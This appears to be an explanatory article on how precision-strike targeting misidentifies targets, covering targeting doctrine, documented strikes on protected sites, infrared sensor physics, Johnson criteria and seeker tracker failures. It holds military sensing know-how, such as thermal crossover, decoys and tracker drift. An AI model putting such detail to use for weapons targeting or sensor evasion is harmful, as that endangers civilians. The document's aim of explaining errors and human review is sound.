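# How weapon sensors misidentify targets, and how human review catches the errors

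## What a precision strike is and where identification can go wrong

A precision strike is an attack on one chosen object, such as a vehicle or a building, with a weapon that steers towards it. Some of these weapons use satellite navigation to fly to a set of coordinates. Others follow a laser spot that an aircraft or a soldier holds on the target, and others carry a seeker, a sensor in the nose that finds and follows the target in flight. Better steering has made these weapons far more likely to hit where they are aimed, but it can't correct a misidentified target, and guided weapons have destroyed schools, hospitals, relief stores and family cars. Analysts who study images, staff officers who check lists of protected sites, lawyers, commanders and the crew can all catch such a mistake, and most of them are far from the weapon. Software now does part of the analysts' work.

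### Accuracy and precision

The usual measure of a weapon's accuracy is its circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half of the shots should fall. *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Markham and Schmitt, 2013) gives a radius of roughly 3,300 feet, or one kilometre, for the B-17 bomber of the Second World War. To be fairly sure of destroying one small target, an air force needed about 1,500 aircraft and 9,000 bombs. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a tail kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, reduces the radius to less than twenty feet, even when the bomb is released fifteen miles from the target. Precision weapons were used in 8.8 percent of attacks in the Gulf War of 1991, and in about two thirds of attacks in the opening phases of the wars in Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003.

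A weapon that lands within a small circle around its aim point can still hit the wrong target. Markham and Schmitt therefore reserve "accuracy" for hitting the aim point and use "precision" more broadly, to include finding and identifying the right target beforehand and judging the result afterwards. They argue that on a complicated battlefield, intelligence and surveillance often matter more to precision than the weapon does. Their example is two American attacks on International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warehouses in Kabul.

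On 16 October 2001 a US Navy F/A-18 dropped 1,000-pound guided bombs on the compound, wounding a guard and burning blankets, tarpaulins and food. The US Department of Defense's *U.S. Inadvertently Strikes ICRC Warehouses* (2001), a press release of the same day, explained that the Taliban stored military equipment in warehouses there, that military vehicles had appeared nearby, and that US forces did not know the ICRC used any of the buildings. Yet every roof had a large red cross on a white background, according to the press releases collected in the ICRC's *Afghanistan, Operation “Enduring Freedom”*, and the organisation sent the American authorities the location again after the attack. On 26 October two Navy jets and then two B-52 bombers dropped eight 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the same compound, which held most of the food and blankets meant for some 55,000 disabled and other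 vulnerable people.

In a preliminary finding, US Central Command blamed the second attack on "human error in the targeting process" without saying at which step the error happened. Markham and Schmitt's conclusion that accuracy played no role is right for the bombs that hit the compound, which landed where the crews aimed them. However, a 500-pound bomb meant for the Red Cross warehouses fell about 700 feet to the south, in a residential area. Central Command suspected a guidance fault.

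### One strike, step by step

A drone's infrared camera, which makes a picture from heat, might show a truck parked forty metres from a village church, with a warm engine and a long load under a cover. Published doctrine on what happens next is mostly American or NATO's, and other forces may divide the work differently. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes a NATO cycle of six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of damage. Studying a whole target system in this cycle can take many months, but a truck may be gone in an hour. For such cases the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), set out a faster sequence called dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They ask for the same rigour in both processes, but accept that staff may have less detail about a fleeting target when they attack it.

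An analyst watching the video first decides whether to report the truck. Detection is seeing that something is there, recognition is telling that it is a truck, and identification is telling that it is an enemy rocket launcher and not a farmer's truck full of irrigation pipe. So far the analyst has only recognized a truck. If it fits the commander's priorities, intelligence and operations staff nominate it as a possible target. Software may have done a first search before the analyst looked. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional attack built from technology already in use, in which algorithms scan satellite images for unusual activity and flag twelve sites in a month. One of them is a disused community centre with unmarked trucks coming and going.

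Staff officers now compare the truck's position with the no-strike list, a database of protected sites that planners must check before an attack, and find the church on it. The truck is not listed, so the staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm an attack would do to civilians and civilian objects near the aim point, including the church. A lawyer advises the commander, who decides whether to attack. Under US doctrine, no number alone determines the decision. When the expected harm exceeds the regional command's criteria for sensitive targets, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

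These checks are based on the principle of distinction, a legal duty codified in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who fight to distinguish military objectives from civilian objects and to attack only military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

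The crew of the attacking aircraft then check the target themselves. They need positive identification, the required level of certainty that an object is a lawful military target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define the term by the kinds of evidence used, such as visual recognition, electronic signals or friend-or-foe systems, and set no percentage. Allies disagree on when positive identification takes place. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy holds that dynamic targets are the only ones for which positive identification always belongs to the mission phase. On that reading, the identification of a building that planners chose in advance can rest on work finished before takeoff. If the truck no longer matches its description, the crew or the commander can abort the attack before the weapon is released or, with some weapons, while it is in flight.

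The person who releases a weapon may not be the person who authorised its release. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the ground force commander, Major General Christopher Donahue, had the final say on the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021.

A strike of this kind has a human in the loop, which means a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves each attack or stands ready to stop it. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, quoted in Heller (2023), counts supervised weapons as autonomous too if they can select and engage targets without further input once someone has switched them on. Such systems are not new. Ekelhof points to the Phalanx gun on warships, which can search for, evaluate and fire at incoming missiles in a fully automated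 mode.

All three labels describe the end of the process, but people shape the attack well before then. *The Human Element in Decisions About the Use of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) traces critical decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

After release, the guidance system controls where the weapon goes. A laser-guided bomb follows the laser spot, so the crew can sometimes steer it into an empty field by moving the laser. A satellite-guided bomb keeps to its coordinates even if a bus pulls up beside the target. A weapon with an imaging seeker follows the part of the image it has locked on to, and a few types send that image back to an operator who can still cancel the attack. Any chance to intervene ends at impact, when the fuze sets off the warhead.

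Analysts then study the video to judge whether the truck is destroyed and whether to recommend a second attack. They can usually see a burnt-out truck, but harm to civilians is harder to see, and Ekelhof notes that after an air attack it may take people on the ground to establish it. An assessment from the air can therefore record a success and miss casualties under the church wall.

### Four errors

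Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation, reported in 2018 that misidentification was the reason for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, US forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Misidentification can result from a blurred image or from a sharp one that observers misread, and these errors need different checks. It helps to distinguish four errors: an ambiguous image, a wrong inference from a clear image, a wrong target file, and a failure to see civilians near a correct target.

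An image of the truck would be ambiguous if it showed too little detail to tell rocket tubes from irrigation pipe. Distance or weather can cause this. So can fire, which makes infrared equipment less useful, and smoke, which can hide a target from the eye. Markham and Schmitt give the example of coalition aircrews who faced both over Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991. A closer pass, a different angle or a different sensor can provide the missing evidence. A crew that can't get it has to choose between risking a false alarm, which is calling a non-target a target, and risking a miss, which is failing to notice a real one. Requiring near-certainty will let some launchers escape, while striking on a hint of a tube will kill some farmers. Changing how much evidence is required for a strike makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely, but better evidence can reduce both.

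Watching a target for longer does little to correct a wrong inference. Before the Kabul strike of August 2021, American personnel watched a car and its occupants for eight hours, and the official investigation called their interpretation "regrettably inaccurate", according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) reports that the strike killed ten members of one family, including an employee of an American aid group. The investigating general thought that the intelligence was probably sound and that the error was in linking it to a particular house. More video would have given the same people more material to interpret in line with the same belief. A reviewer who had not formed that belief, and whose job was to ask what else a man loading a car could be doing, might have helped.

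When US personnel attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in October 2015, they believed they were attacking a different building several hundred metres away, as JURIST's *Pentagon determines human error caused Afghanistan hospital bombing* (2015) reported. Even a fully accurate file on the intended building might not have prevented the mistake.

When the target file is wrong, a crew may see a building clearly, match it to its description, and still strike the wrong target. On 28 February 2026, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, in the deadliest reported strike of the American and Israeli war against that country (Frankel, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*). The United States had earlier classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool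 that was not linked to the official target database, according to American press reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Checking for this error is dull clerical work. A reviewer looks up how old the image is, who last confirmed the building's use, and whether any other database contains conflicting information. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the imagery a targeter receives is "just the start" and that reliance on outdated images was common.

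The Red Cross warehouses also fit this description. CNN's *U.S. Military Criticized for Bombing Errors* (2001) reported that the Taliban had sometimes parked vehicles beside them for cover. If so, someone drew a wrong conclusion about the buildings from real military vehicles, and that conclusion went into the file as fact. A fresh look at the roofs might have caught the error, but a bomb guided to coordinates can hit a roof that no one in the aircraft has looked at.

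Civilians can go unseen even when the target is correctly identified. A crew may have a current file and positive identification of the truck as a launcher, yet not see a family asleep in the church porch. In 2019 Islamic State fighters attacked the Syrian Democratic Forces, an American partner, who asked for air support. *Mistakes in War* (2024) reports that the US ground force commander authorised strikes after receiving confirmation that the area held no civilians. The strikes killed civilians as well as fighters. In detection terms, failing to see civilians is a miss in the search for people rather than for targets, so greater certainty about the launcher does not prevent it. Identifying the launcher can even make such a miss more likely, because a camera zoomed in far enough to identify a launch tube no longer shows the road.

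The check has to cover the target's surroundings, preferably before a strike becomes urgent. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan put more effort into establishing the pattern of life in an area, meaning what civilians there normally do and when. Lewis judges from the available data that this and related changes in planning reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. Establishing a pattern of life takes time, and a truck with a warm engine may leave before that work is done.

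## How an infrared seeker forms an image, and why different objects can look alike

An infrared camera makes an image from radiation that the eye can't detect. Every object emits some of it, so the camera works in complete darkness, and a truck with a warm engine usually stands out against a cool field. The shade of grey at each point in the image shows how much infrared radiation reached the camera from that direction. Two quite different objects can send the same amount and appear in the same shade. The image resembles a black-and-white photograph, which tempts viewers to read it as one.

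The seeker in a weapon's nose and the camera under a drone form images in the same way, but the seeker's lens has to fit inside the weapon, and at a given wavelength a smaller lens produces a blurrier image. In many weapons, no person sees the seeker's image. The public research on what people can recognize in infrared images comes mostly from US Army laboratories and concerns trained viewers at a display, so it is a better guide to the drone's camera than to the seeker.

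### From a warm surface to a grey picture

The truck emits part of the radiation that reaches the lens, and its surfaces reflect the rest from the sky, the sun and the ground. A daylight camera relies on differences in how well surfaces reflect light. A thermal camera relies mainly on differences in how much they emit, as FAS's *Atmospheric Effects on Electro-optics*, a US Air Force weather course on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, explains. The emitted part follows a simple law:

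M = εσT⁴

Here M is the power that each square metre of surface emits, T is the temperature in kelvin, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction, between 0 and 1, of the power that a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature. Most paints have a high emissivity, and bare metals have a low one.

An object's brightness in an infrared image depends on its emissivity as well as its temperature. A painted truck door at 290 K (17°C) with an emissivity of 0.95 emits about 381 watts per square metre. A bare metal panel with an emissivity of 0.3 has to reach about 387 K (114°C) to emit as much. Ignoring reflections, a camera that collected all this radiation would show the two as equally bright.

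Real thermal cameras collect only some wavelengths. Air absorbs many of the others, so the cameras use two bands in which it is fairly clear. *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, a US Army report by Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), gives these as 3 to 5 micrometres (mid-wave) and 8 to 12 micrometres (long-wave). At a wavelength of 10 micrometres, the metal panel looks as bright as the door when the panel is at about 376 K, but at 4 micrometres it needs to be at only about 320 K. A panel at 350 K would therefore look brighter than the door to a mid-wave camera and darker than the door to a long-wave one.

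Reflections also affect how warm an object looks. A surface that emits poorly reflects well, so a bare metal roof reflects the sky. If a clear sky radiates like a surface at 250 K, a metal roof at 290 K sends out about as much radiation as a perfect emitter at 264 K, or −9°C. A painted roof beside it at the same temperature would look about 24 degrees warmer. A cloudy sky radiates more, which shrinks the difference, so two roofs that look different on a clear night can look alike on a cloudy one.

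The air between the truck and the camera then weakens the contrast. *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) reduces the real temperature difference between target and background with distance, at a rate that depends on the atmosphere. Suppose the truck is 4°C warmer than the field. If the air reduces contrast at a rate of 0.2 per kilometre, the difference appears as about 1.5°C from 5 km away. In thicker air, with a rate of 0.5 per kilometre, it appears as only about a third of a degree from the same distance.

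Next, the lens focuses the radiation onto a grid of detectors. Diffraction in the lens blurs fine detail, each detector averages the radiation from a small patch of the scene, and the detection process adds random noise. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs show these effects in thermal images of a tank. When the tank has been driving, its engine and road wheels are hot and its shape is clear. When it is seen from farther away and magnified to the same size on the screen, its shape is blurred. When the tank has cooled, an operator can make it visible again by turning up the gain, but this amplifies the noise along with the signal, and a cold enough tank can't be distinguished from the noise.

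Finally, the display turns the signal into shades of grey, using settings the operator chooses. Civil Air Patrol's *Thermal Imaging System Operator In-Flight Guide* (2023), written for the volunteer auxiliary of the US Air Force, describes a switch that changes whether hot objects appear white or black. Operators also have to recalibrate the infrared camera when the weather or temperature changes, when the image becomes noisy, and after 30 to 45 minutes of use. Sunlight on the screen can reduce contrast as much as haze does. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs add that thermal images are very hard for untrained people to interpret, even when the equipment is working well.

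### Why the truck can vanish, or look like something else

*YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025), a paper on recognition software, describes two effects that make vehicles hard to tell apart in infrared. Weather, time of day and viewing angle change how a vehicle looks from one image to the next, and distance removes the details that distinguish it from other vehicles. As a result, a pickup at noon may look more like another vehicle of its size than like the same pickup at midnight.

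Thermal contrast, the difference in received infrared radiation between an object and its background, changes with the time of day because materials warm and cool at different rates. A steel bridge heats quickly in the sun and cools quickly after sunset, while the river under it hardly changes temperature. The bridge therefore looks brighter than the river in the afternoon and darker late at night. At some point in the evening, and again in the morning, the two are equally bright and the bridge disappears from the image, an effect called thermal crossover.

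Some materials lose contrast for much longer than a moment at dusk. *ThermalDiffusion* (2025) cites a 24-hour study in which soil and vegetation had nearly identical brightness from eight in the evening until six in the morning, and two to three times as much contrast by day. A warm truck might be obvious all night, while the image failed to show the field boundary and farm track beside it that would help an analyst judge why it was there. Water looks cooler than land by day and warmer after sunset. *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild* (2024) includes two images of the same place in Duck, North Carolina, taken at different hours, in which land and water have swapped shades. Someone who compares last night's image with this afternoon's without knowing this will mistake the swap for a change on the ground.

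Warm surroundings can also hide cars and people. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022) describes a drone test over a highway in northern Virginia in which software that used only the thermal image did poorly at finding cars. The likely causes were the camera's low resolution and the warm asphalt, which left little contrast between the cars and the road. In *WiSARD* (2023), a collection of images for wilderness search and rescue, thermal software completely missed people on a rocky shore, while software using an ordinary camera found them. Both tests measured software, but a person looking at the same thermal images faces the same lack of contrast.

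Sunshine causes a different problem because it heats too many things. After a hot afternoon, a tin roof, a boulder and an idle tractor may all look as bright as the truck. Such objects are clutter, which means anything in the scene that resembles a target or hides one. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs show two thermal images with the same hot target in the same place, equally distinct from the ground right around it. The target is easy to find in the first image, where it is the hottest thing in view, but hard to find in the second, where the objects behind it have grown much hotter. They estimate that clutter can change the distance at which people find a target by a factor of four, more than almost any feature of the sensor's design.

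The truck's warm engine shows only that it ran recently. Many armies use trucks built on commercial chassis, so a supply truck and a delivery lorry that both parked ten minutes ago can have the same hot bonnet, exhaust and tyres. Even purpose-built military vehicles can look almost the same as protected ones. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) shows two British FV434 armoured vehicles side by side, one used by engineers and the other by medics, that differ in little besides their small painted emblems.

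Bad weather reduces both contrast and detail. Rain and wind bring surfaces closer to the same temperature, and water in the air absorbs and scatters the infrared they emit. The General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, reviewed the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War (GAO, 1996). Pilots had reported that cloud, rain, fog, smoke and even high humidity seriously degraded their infrared, electro-optical and laser systems. According to GAO, they couldn't always tell whether a presumed target was a tank or a truck, or whether it had already been destroyed. GAO recommended that the Pentagon examine how to improve its sensors in varying weather.

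That seems to conflict with the common claim that infrared works where the eye fails. Loye (1997), in *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras*, an article by a technical adviser to the Red Cross, says these cameras can see through smoke, foliage and light rain. The two accounts can both be right, because the result depends on the amount of smoke or water in the way and the size of the particles. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, complain that researchers have seldom measured either, and that a label such as "heavy fog" is arbitrary. Published experience therefore supports a general warning about weather better than it supports any particular distance.

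A tree or tarpaulin may hide the part of the truck that would identify it. Partial cover can also occur within a single pixel, which may take in both the edge of the truck and some of the field and record a blend of the two. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) gives the example of an animal at 20°C that fills 30 percent of a pixel, with ground at 5°C filling the rest. If both emit equally well, the pixel reads a little under 10°C, a temperature that nothing in the scene has. Images of small or distant objects consist largely of such edge pixels.

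The angle of view determines which features are visible. Sjaardema and colleagues report that the share of aircraft viewers identified correctly varied by as much as 60 percent between views of the same target. In an experiment with smoke, viewers' chance of detecting a tank was over 30 percent better from the side than from the front. From straight above, a covered bundle of irrigation pipe and a covered set of rocket tubes may both look like long warm rectangles on a truck bed.

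An infrared image contains only brightness and shape, so a decoy that reproduces enough of both can pass for the object it imitates. Viewers may then need other evidence, such as movement or a radio signal.

### How much detail a viewer needs

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, published a way to predict what people could make out through a viewing device. Observers viewed scale models of military vehicles and charts of black and white bars through image intensifiers, which amplify faint visible and near-infrared light. Johnson found the narrowest bars they could tell apart at a given contrast and counted how many pairs of bars, one dark and one light, would fit across the vehicle. Engineers call each pair a line pair or a cycle.

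The counts at which half of the answers were right became known as Johnson's criteria. Sjaardema and colleagues give them as 1.0 line pair (±0.25) for detection, 4.0 (±0.8) for recognition and 6.4 (±1.5) for identification. A fourth task, telling which way the object was facing, required 1.4. Identification in these tests meant naming the type of vehicle, not saying whose it was. Johnson meant the numbers as a rough guide for one Army branch, but they came to be widely used, and in 1974 he and a colleague extended the method to thermal cameras.

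The method is easy to apply to the truck. Suppose it is 2.3 metres high and each pixel of the camera covers an angle of 0.1 milliradian, which is 10 centimetres at a distance of one kilometre. At 5 km a pixel covers half a metre, so the truck is 4.6 pixels high. A line pair needs at least two pixels, one for the dark bar and one for the light, so the truck spans about 2.3 line pairs. In general

N = H / (2αR)

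where N is the number of line pairs, H the height of the truck, α the angle of one pixel in radians and R the distance. Halving the distance doubles the count.

To turn line pairs into probabilities, Sjaardema and colleagues give a formula from the 1974 work. If r is the number of line pairs divided by the number needed for a 50 percent chance, the probability is rᴱ / (1 + rᴱ), with E = 2.7 + 0.7r. Johnson's original thresholds then give these results:

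| Distance | Line pairs on the truck | Detection | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 2.3 | 97% | 15% | 5% |
| 2.5 km | 4.6 | over 99% | 62% | 26% |
| 1.5 km | 7.7 | over 99% | 93% | 65% |

At 5 km a viewer will almost certainly notice something warm near the church but usually won't be able to tell what class of vehicle it is. At 2.5 km the viewer can begin to distinguish the cab from the bed, and more often than not will correctly call it a truck. Even at 1.5 km, about one viewer in three will get the type wrong. Viewers succeed half the time at about 11.5 km for detection, 2.9 km for recognition and 1.8 km for identification, so over several kilometres a crew can watch an object that it can't classify.

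These figures are optimistic because they assume that no resolution is lost to the lens, the air or poor contrast. Clutter can make even detection, the easiest task, much harder. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which detection required 0.5 line pairs in a plain scene but 2.5 in a cluttered one. With that higher threshold, the chance of detecting the truck at 5 km drops from 97 percent to about 43 percent.

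The low threshold for detection also means that observers detect objects that are not targets. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs describe an observer who searches with a wide view, zooms in on anything interesting and usually finds several wrong objects before the right one. In their search experiments, with a good sensor and many targets present, observers typically changed the view three times before they found one. A blob with one line pair across it is a reason to look closer, and treating it as a found target would produce a great many false alarms.

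### What the later metric corrected

Johnson's method rates an imaging system only by the finest detail a viewer can make out. Two cameras with the same limit can differ in how strongly they show coarser features, such as the outline of a truck's cab or the gap under its bed. Johnson's method scores them equally, even though one gives a clearly better picture. It also can't predict the benefit of digitally sharpening an image, and it tends to overrate noisy images.

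The Targeting Task Performance metric, which Vollmerhausen and Jacobs set out in 2004, counts detail at every scale and gives more credit where the contrast is well above what the viewer needs:

TTP = ∫ √(C / C₀(ξ)) dξ

Here ξ is the fineness of the detail, C is the contrast of the target as it reaches the sensor, and C₀ is the lowest contrast a person using that sensor and display can make out at that fineness. The sum runs over every scale at which C is greater than C₀. Because of the square root, extra contrast helps less and less. In the Army's experiments, this formula predicted people's performance better than Johnson's method for both thermal and visible images.

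The newer model also corrects for lucky guesses. If a test offers three classes (tank, truck and armoured personnel carrier), someone who sees nothing will be right a third of the time. A score of 50 percent on such a test therefore corresponds to recognizing only about a quarter of the vehicles. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs calculate that a Johnson threshold of 3 line pairs for this task becomes about 5.4 after correcting for guessing. Johnson's published data had no such correction, so "a 50 percent chance of recognition" may overstate how often observers actually recognized the target.

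Neither model can predict the distance at which a person will identify a given vehicle, because that distance depends on which other vehicles it might be. When experimenters removed three look-alikes from a set of twelve military vehicles, the detail needed to identify the rest fell from 23.3 to 20.0 in the units of the newer metric. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs give an example from the 1991 war, in which Iraq had Soviet-designed T-72 tanks and Egypt, on the American side, had both American M60s and Soviet T-62s. Telling an Iraqi T-72 from an Egyptian M60 was fairly easy, but telling it from an Egyptian T-62 required a better image. For the truck by the church, the list of alternatives has to include civilian trucks with pipes on the back, but the published test sets consist mostly of military vehicles.

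Better images don't remove every mistake either. In the Army's tests, the average score of about twenty trained observers levelled off at 90 percent even at close range, and the remaining errors had no link to image quality, training or apparent motivation. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs did not know whether the same rate holds in the field. There is little reason to expect a tired crew to do better, because the observers worked in a laboratory and had already passed a test on the exact vehicles they would see.

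### A church, a barn and a storage building

Buildings are large, so a camera can usually put enough line pairs across them. At 5 km the same camera puts 12 line pairs across a church 12 metres wide, nearly twice what Johnson's observers needed to identify a vehicle. But a village church, a barn and a storage building can all be long rectangles with pitched roofs, thick walls and few windows. If all three are covered with the same tiles or sheet metal, they will warm together in the morning and cool together in the evening.

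The features that distinguish the church may be small. A cross on the gable might be 1.5 metres tall with arms 10 centimetres thick. At 5 km, each arm fills a fifth of a pixel's width, and the camera blends it with the roof or sky behind it. At 1.5 km, each arm fills two thirds of a pixel's width, and the cross may show if its temperature differs from that of the background. A tower is easier to recognise than a cross if the camera views it from the side. From overhead, the tower looks like a small square at one end of a rectangle.

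Heat gives only ambiguous clues about what is inside a building. A warm roof on a winter morning could mean a congregation in a heated building, a barn full of cattle or a workshop with its machines running. The camera records only outer surfaces, and ordinary window glass blocks most long-wave infrared, so a building with sixty people at prayer may look the same as one with sixty cows.

Colour and lettering mostly disappear in an infrared image. Red and white paint appear as the same grey if they have the same temperature and emissivity, and so do a sign and the words on it. Loye explains that even a standard red cross on a white background, a marking meant to prevent attacks, is invisible to a thermal camera because the cross and its background are at the same temperature. The red crosses on the warehouse roofs in Kabul could therefore have been clearly visible to the eye but missing from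 an infrared image.

The ICRC looked for a remedy between 1993 and 1995 by testing adhesive tape that reflects infrared well. The tape works best when it faces the sky, presumably because it then reflects the cold sky and looks darker than the cloth around it. In November 1995, a Swiss military aircraft flew over a roof with four flags carrying taped crosses, from 2 to 10 metres wide, and its infrared camera detected them by day and night. The larger flags were easier to see, and a thin film of dew made the crosses less visible. In a test at sea in March 1995, under thick cloud and steady rain, observers in a helicopter had difficulty identifying taped crosses of 1.3 square metres on a lifeboat. A marking can therefore work in infrared, but only with the right material and in suitable weather, and few village churches have such a marking.

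Even a perfect image would not settle whether a building may lawfully be attacked, because that can depend on its current use. A building with a tower and a cross may hold a congregation, store ammunition or stand empty, and a congregation may meet in a former warehouse that still looks like a warehouse in every kind of image. A building's shape can show what it was built for, but determining its current use requires watching it over time or getting information from people who know the place.

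### Daylight video and imaging radar

Daylight video shows colour, lettering and painted emblems that infrared loses, and its shadows reveal the height of a tower. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which viewers needed 7.5 line pairs with visible images and 11.5 with infrared ones. The experimenter suspected that the loss of details such as paint colour explained the gap. With the same number of pixels, an infrared viewer would have had to be about a third closer to do as well. A 2008 study of small boats found the reverse, with viewers needing 4.0 line pairs for visible images and 2.8 for mid-wave infrared. Its visible images were in greyscale, so the advantage of daylight video may depend largely on whether colour matters to the task.

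Ordinary video fails in the dark and often in smoke, and it can miss warm objects behind leaves. In the *WiSARD* images, the thermal software found a partly hidden person whom the visual software missed, the opposite of the result on the rocky shore. Many aircraft carry both cameras, and in the Civil Air Patrol's system the operator switches between them with a button. When an object looks like different things in the two pictures, the crew learns something that neither picture would have shown alone.

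Imaging radar sends out microwaves and builds a picture from their echoes, so it needs neither daylight nor warmth. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on synthetic aperture radar, the usual kind of imaging radar, describes it as working in nearly all weather. The pictures are harder to read than photographs. Random interference between echoes adds a grain called speckle, and the geometry is distorted because radar places objects by their distance. If the top of a steeple is closer to the aircraft than its base, the steeple appears to lean towards the radar, across the ground in front of the church. Metal objects often return strong echoes, which would help to find the truck, but radar doesn't record whether the truck's engine is warm. Like infrared, it also doesn't record the colour of a painted emblem.

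## How a weapon locks on to a target, and how the lock can be on the wrong object

Suppose the crew have decided that the truck beside the church is a rocket launcher and plan to attack it with a missile that has an imaging infrared seeker. As the missile shakes, turns and gets closer, it needs the truck's direction many times a second in order to steer. It gets this from a lock, which means that the seeker is following a chosen patch of the image. Software measures how far the patch has moved in the image, motors turn the seeker back towards it, and the fins steer the missile to match. This process uses only patches of grey, so the identification of the truck as a rocket launcher comes only from the crew.

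Manufacturers publish little about the trackers in current weapons, so outsiders rely largely on information about older American missiles and on civilian research with thermal video.

### Two ways to follow a patch

A contrast tracker places a small window, called a gate, around the spot the pilot chose. Inside the gate, it selects the pixels that are brighter than their surroundings by more than a set amount (or darker, for a cold object on warm ground) and calculates their centre, which the missile steers toward. The gate follows these pixels from frame to frame and grows as the object fills more of the picture.

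A correlation tracker stores a small piece of the picture at the moment of lock. In each new frame it slides the stored piece over the area where the truck ought to be and scores the mismatch at every position. A simple score is

D(u, v) = Σ [I(x + u, y + v) − T(x, y)]²

T is the brightness of a pixel in the stored piece, I is the brightness of a pixel in the new frame, and u and v are the sideways and vertical shifts. The sum runs over every pixel in the stored piece. The tracker takes the position with the smallest D as the truck's new position. Some position always has the smallest D, even after the truck has driven off, so the designer has to set a limit on D above which the tracker reports that it has lost the lock. If the limit is too low, the tracker drops the truck when the truck turns a corner, but if it is too high, the tracker may follow something else.

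Neither calculation uses any information about what the object is. A steady lock is evidence that the patch is easy to follow, and a boulder heated by the sun all afternoon may be easier to follow than a truck. *The Many Battles of Maverick* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1983) quotes an American general admitting that early infrared trackers for the Maverick, an air-to-ground missile, could be fooled by cannon fire and "hot rocks". An earlier version with a television camera had similar trouble. In Vietnam, one crew fired it at what they thought was an enemy tank, and it destroyed a leafy bush nearby.

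A pilot can also have a good idea what an object is but be unable to lock a weapon on to it. In *A-10s over Kosovo* (Haave and Haun, 2003), Haave describes finding a trailer in a wood during the 1999 air campaign. Through binoculars he saw that it carried metal canisters the size of radar-guided missiles. He had a fair idea of what it was, but he couldn't get a Maverick to lock on to it because of the trees.

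The infrared Maverick scored 20 direct hits in 26 launches on a test range. That result measures how well the missile worked once a pilot had chosen an object to hit. An Air Force official also told Congress that the missile had shown a 60 to 80 percent probability of acquiring a valid target. That figure comes closer to measuring identification, but it doesn't separate the times a pilot found nothing from the times a pilot locked on to the wrong object. Congress's auditors objected that the pilots had learned the landmarks by flying over the same small areas repeatedly. The Air Force answered that pilots would know their areas in wartime too. The magazine, which otherwise defended the missile, said bluntly that no device then in existence could tell an enemy tank from a friendly one at any reasonable standoff range, and that choosing the target was the pilot's responsibility.

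### How a lock ends up on something else

A lock that starts on the truck may not stay there. If a tractor with a hot engine pulls up behind the truck, the two can merge into one bright patch. If the two vehicles' patches are equal, a contrast tracker calculates a centre halfway between them, which may be bare ground. When the vehicles separate again, the gate may follow either one. A correlation tracker can also confuse two vehicles of the same shape, because they give almost the same mismatch score. *DCFG* (2025), a paper on thermal tracking software, shows five sample videos. In three of them, two older trackers failed to stay accurately on the target once similar objects appeared, while the new tracker stayed on it. Designers have a reason to choose videos that favour their own tracker, so the samples show that such failures happen but are weak evidence of how often.

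A tracker can also switch to the wrong object when its target goes behind cover. When the truck drives behind the church, the tracker can give up, or it can use the truck's speed to predict where and when it will come out. A delivery van that emerges at about the right moment may fit that prediction. *RAMCT* (2025) gives two examples in which existing thermal trackers failed to find their targets again after something partly hid them. *Understanding Identity Continuity in Thermal Video through Scene-Level Consistency* (2026), which deals with pedestrians, attributes the difficulty to the lack of colour and texture in thermal images, which leaves little to distinguish the person who went behind a wall from the person who came out.

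The picture also changes as the missile gets closer. With the example camera used earlier, the truck is 4.6 pixels high at 5 km and 46 pixels high at 500 metres. One warm blob becomes a bonnet, a cab and a cargo bed, each with its own brightness. A piece of picture stored at 5 km no longer matches, so a correlation tracker has to keep replacing it, and each replacement can take in a little more of the background. After enough replacements, the stored piece may be mostly church wall. Engineers call this drift, and it is hard to notice because the lock never breaks. A contrast tracker stores no picture, but it can also move off its target. The early television Maverick steered for the centre of a patch of contrast, and American crews who replayed videotapes of their attacks learned that its gate could move on to a shadow almost unnoticed.

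Even in plain view, the truck may fade into the background when it drives from cool grass onto warm asphalt. This loss of contrast is called thermal crossover. *CST Anti-UAV* (2025), a collection of thermal videos for testing software that follows small drones, labels it as one of six standard difficulties, along with others such as cover, change of size and moving clutter behind the target.

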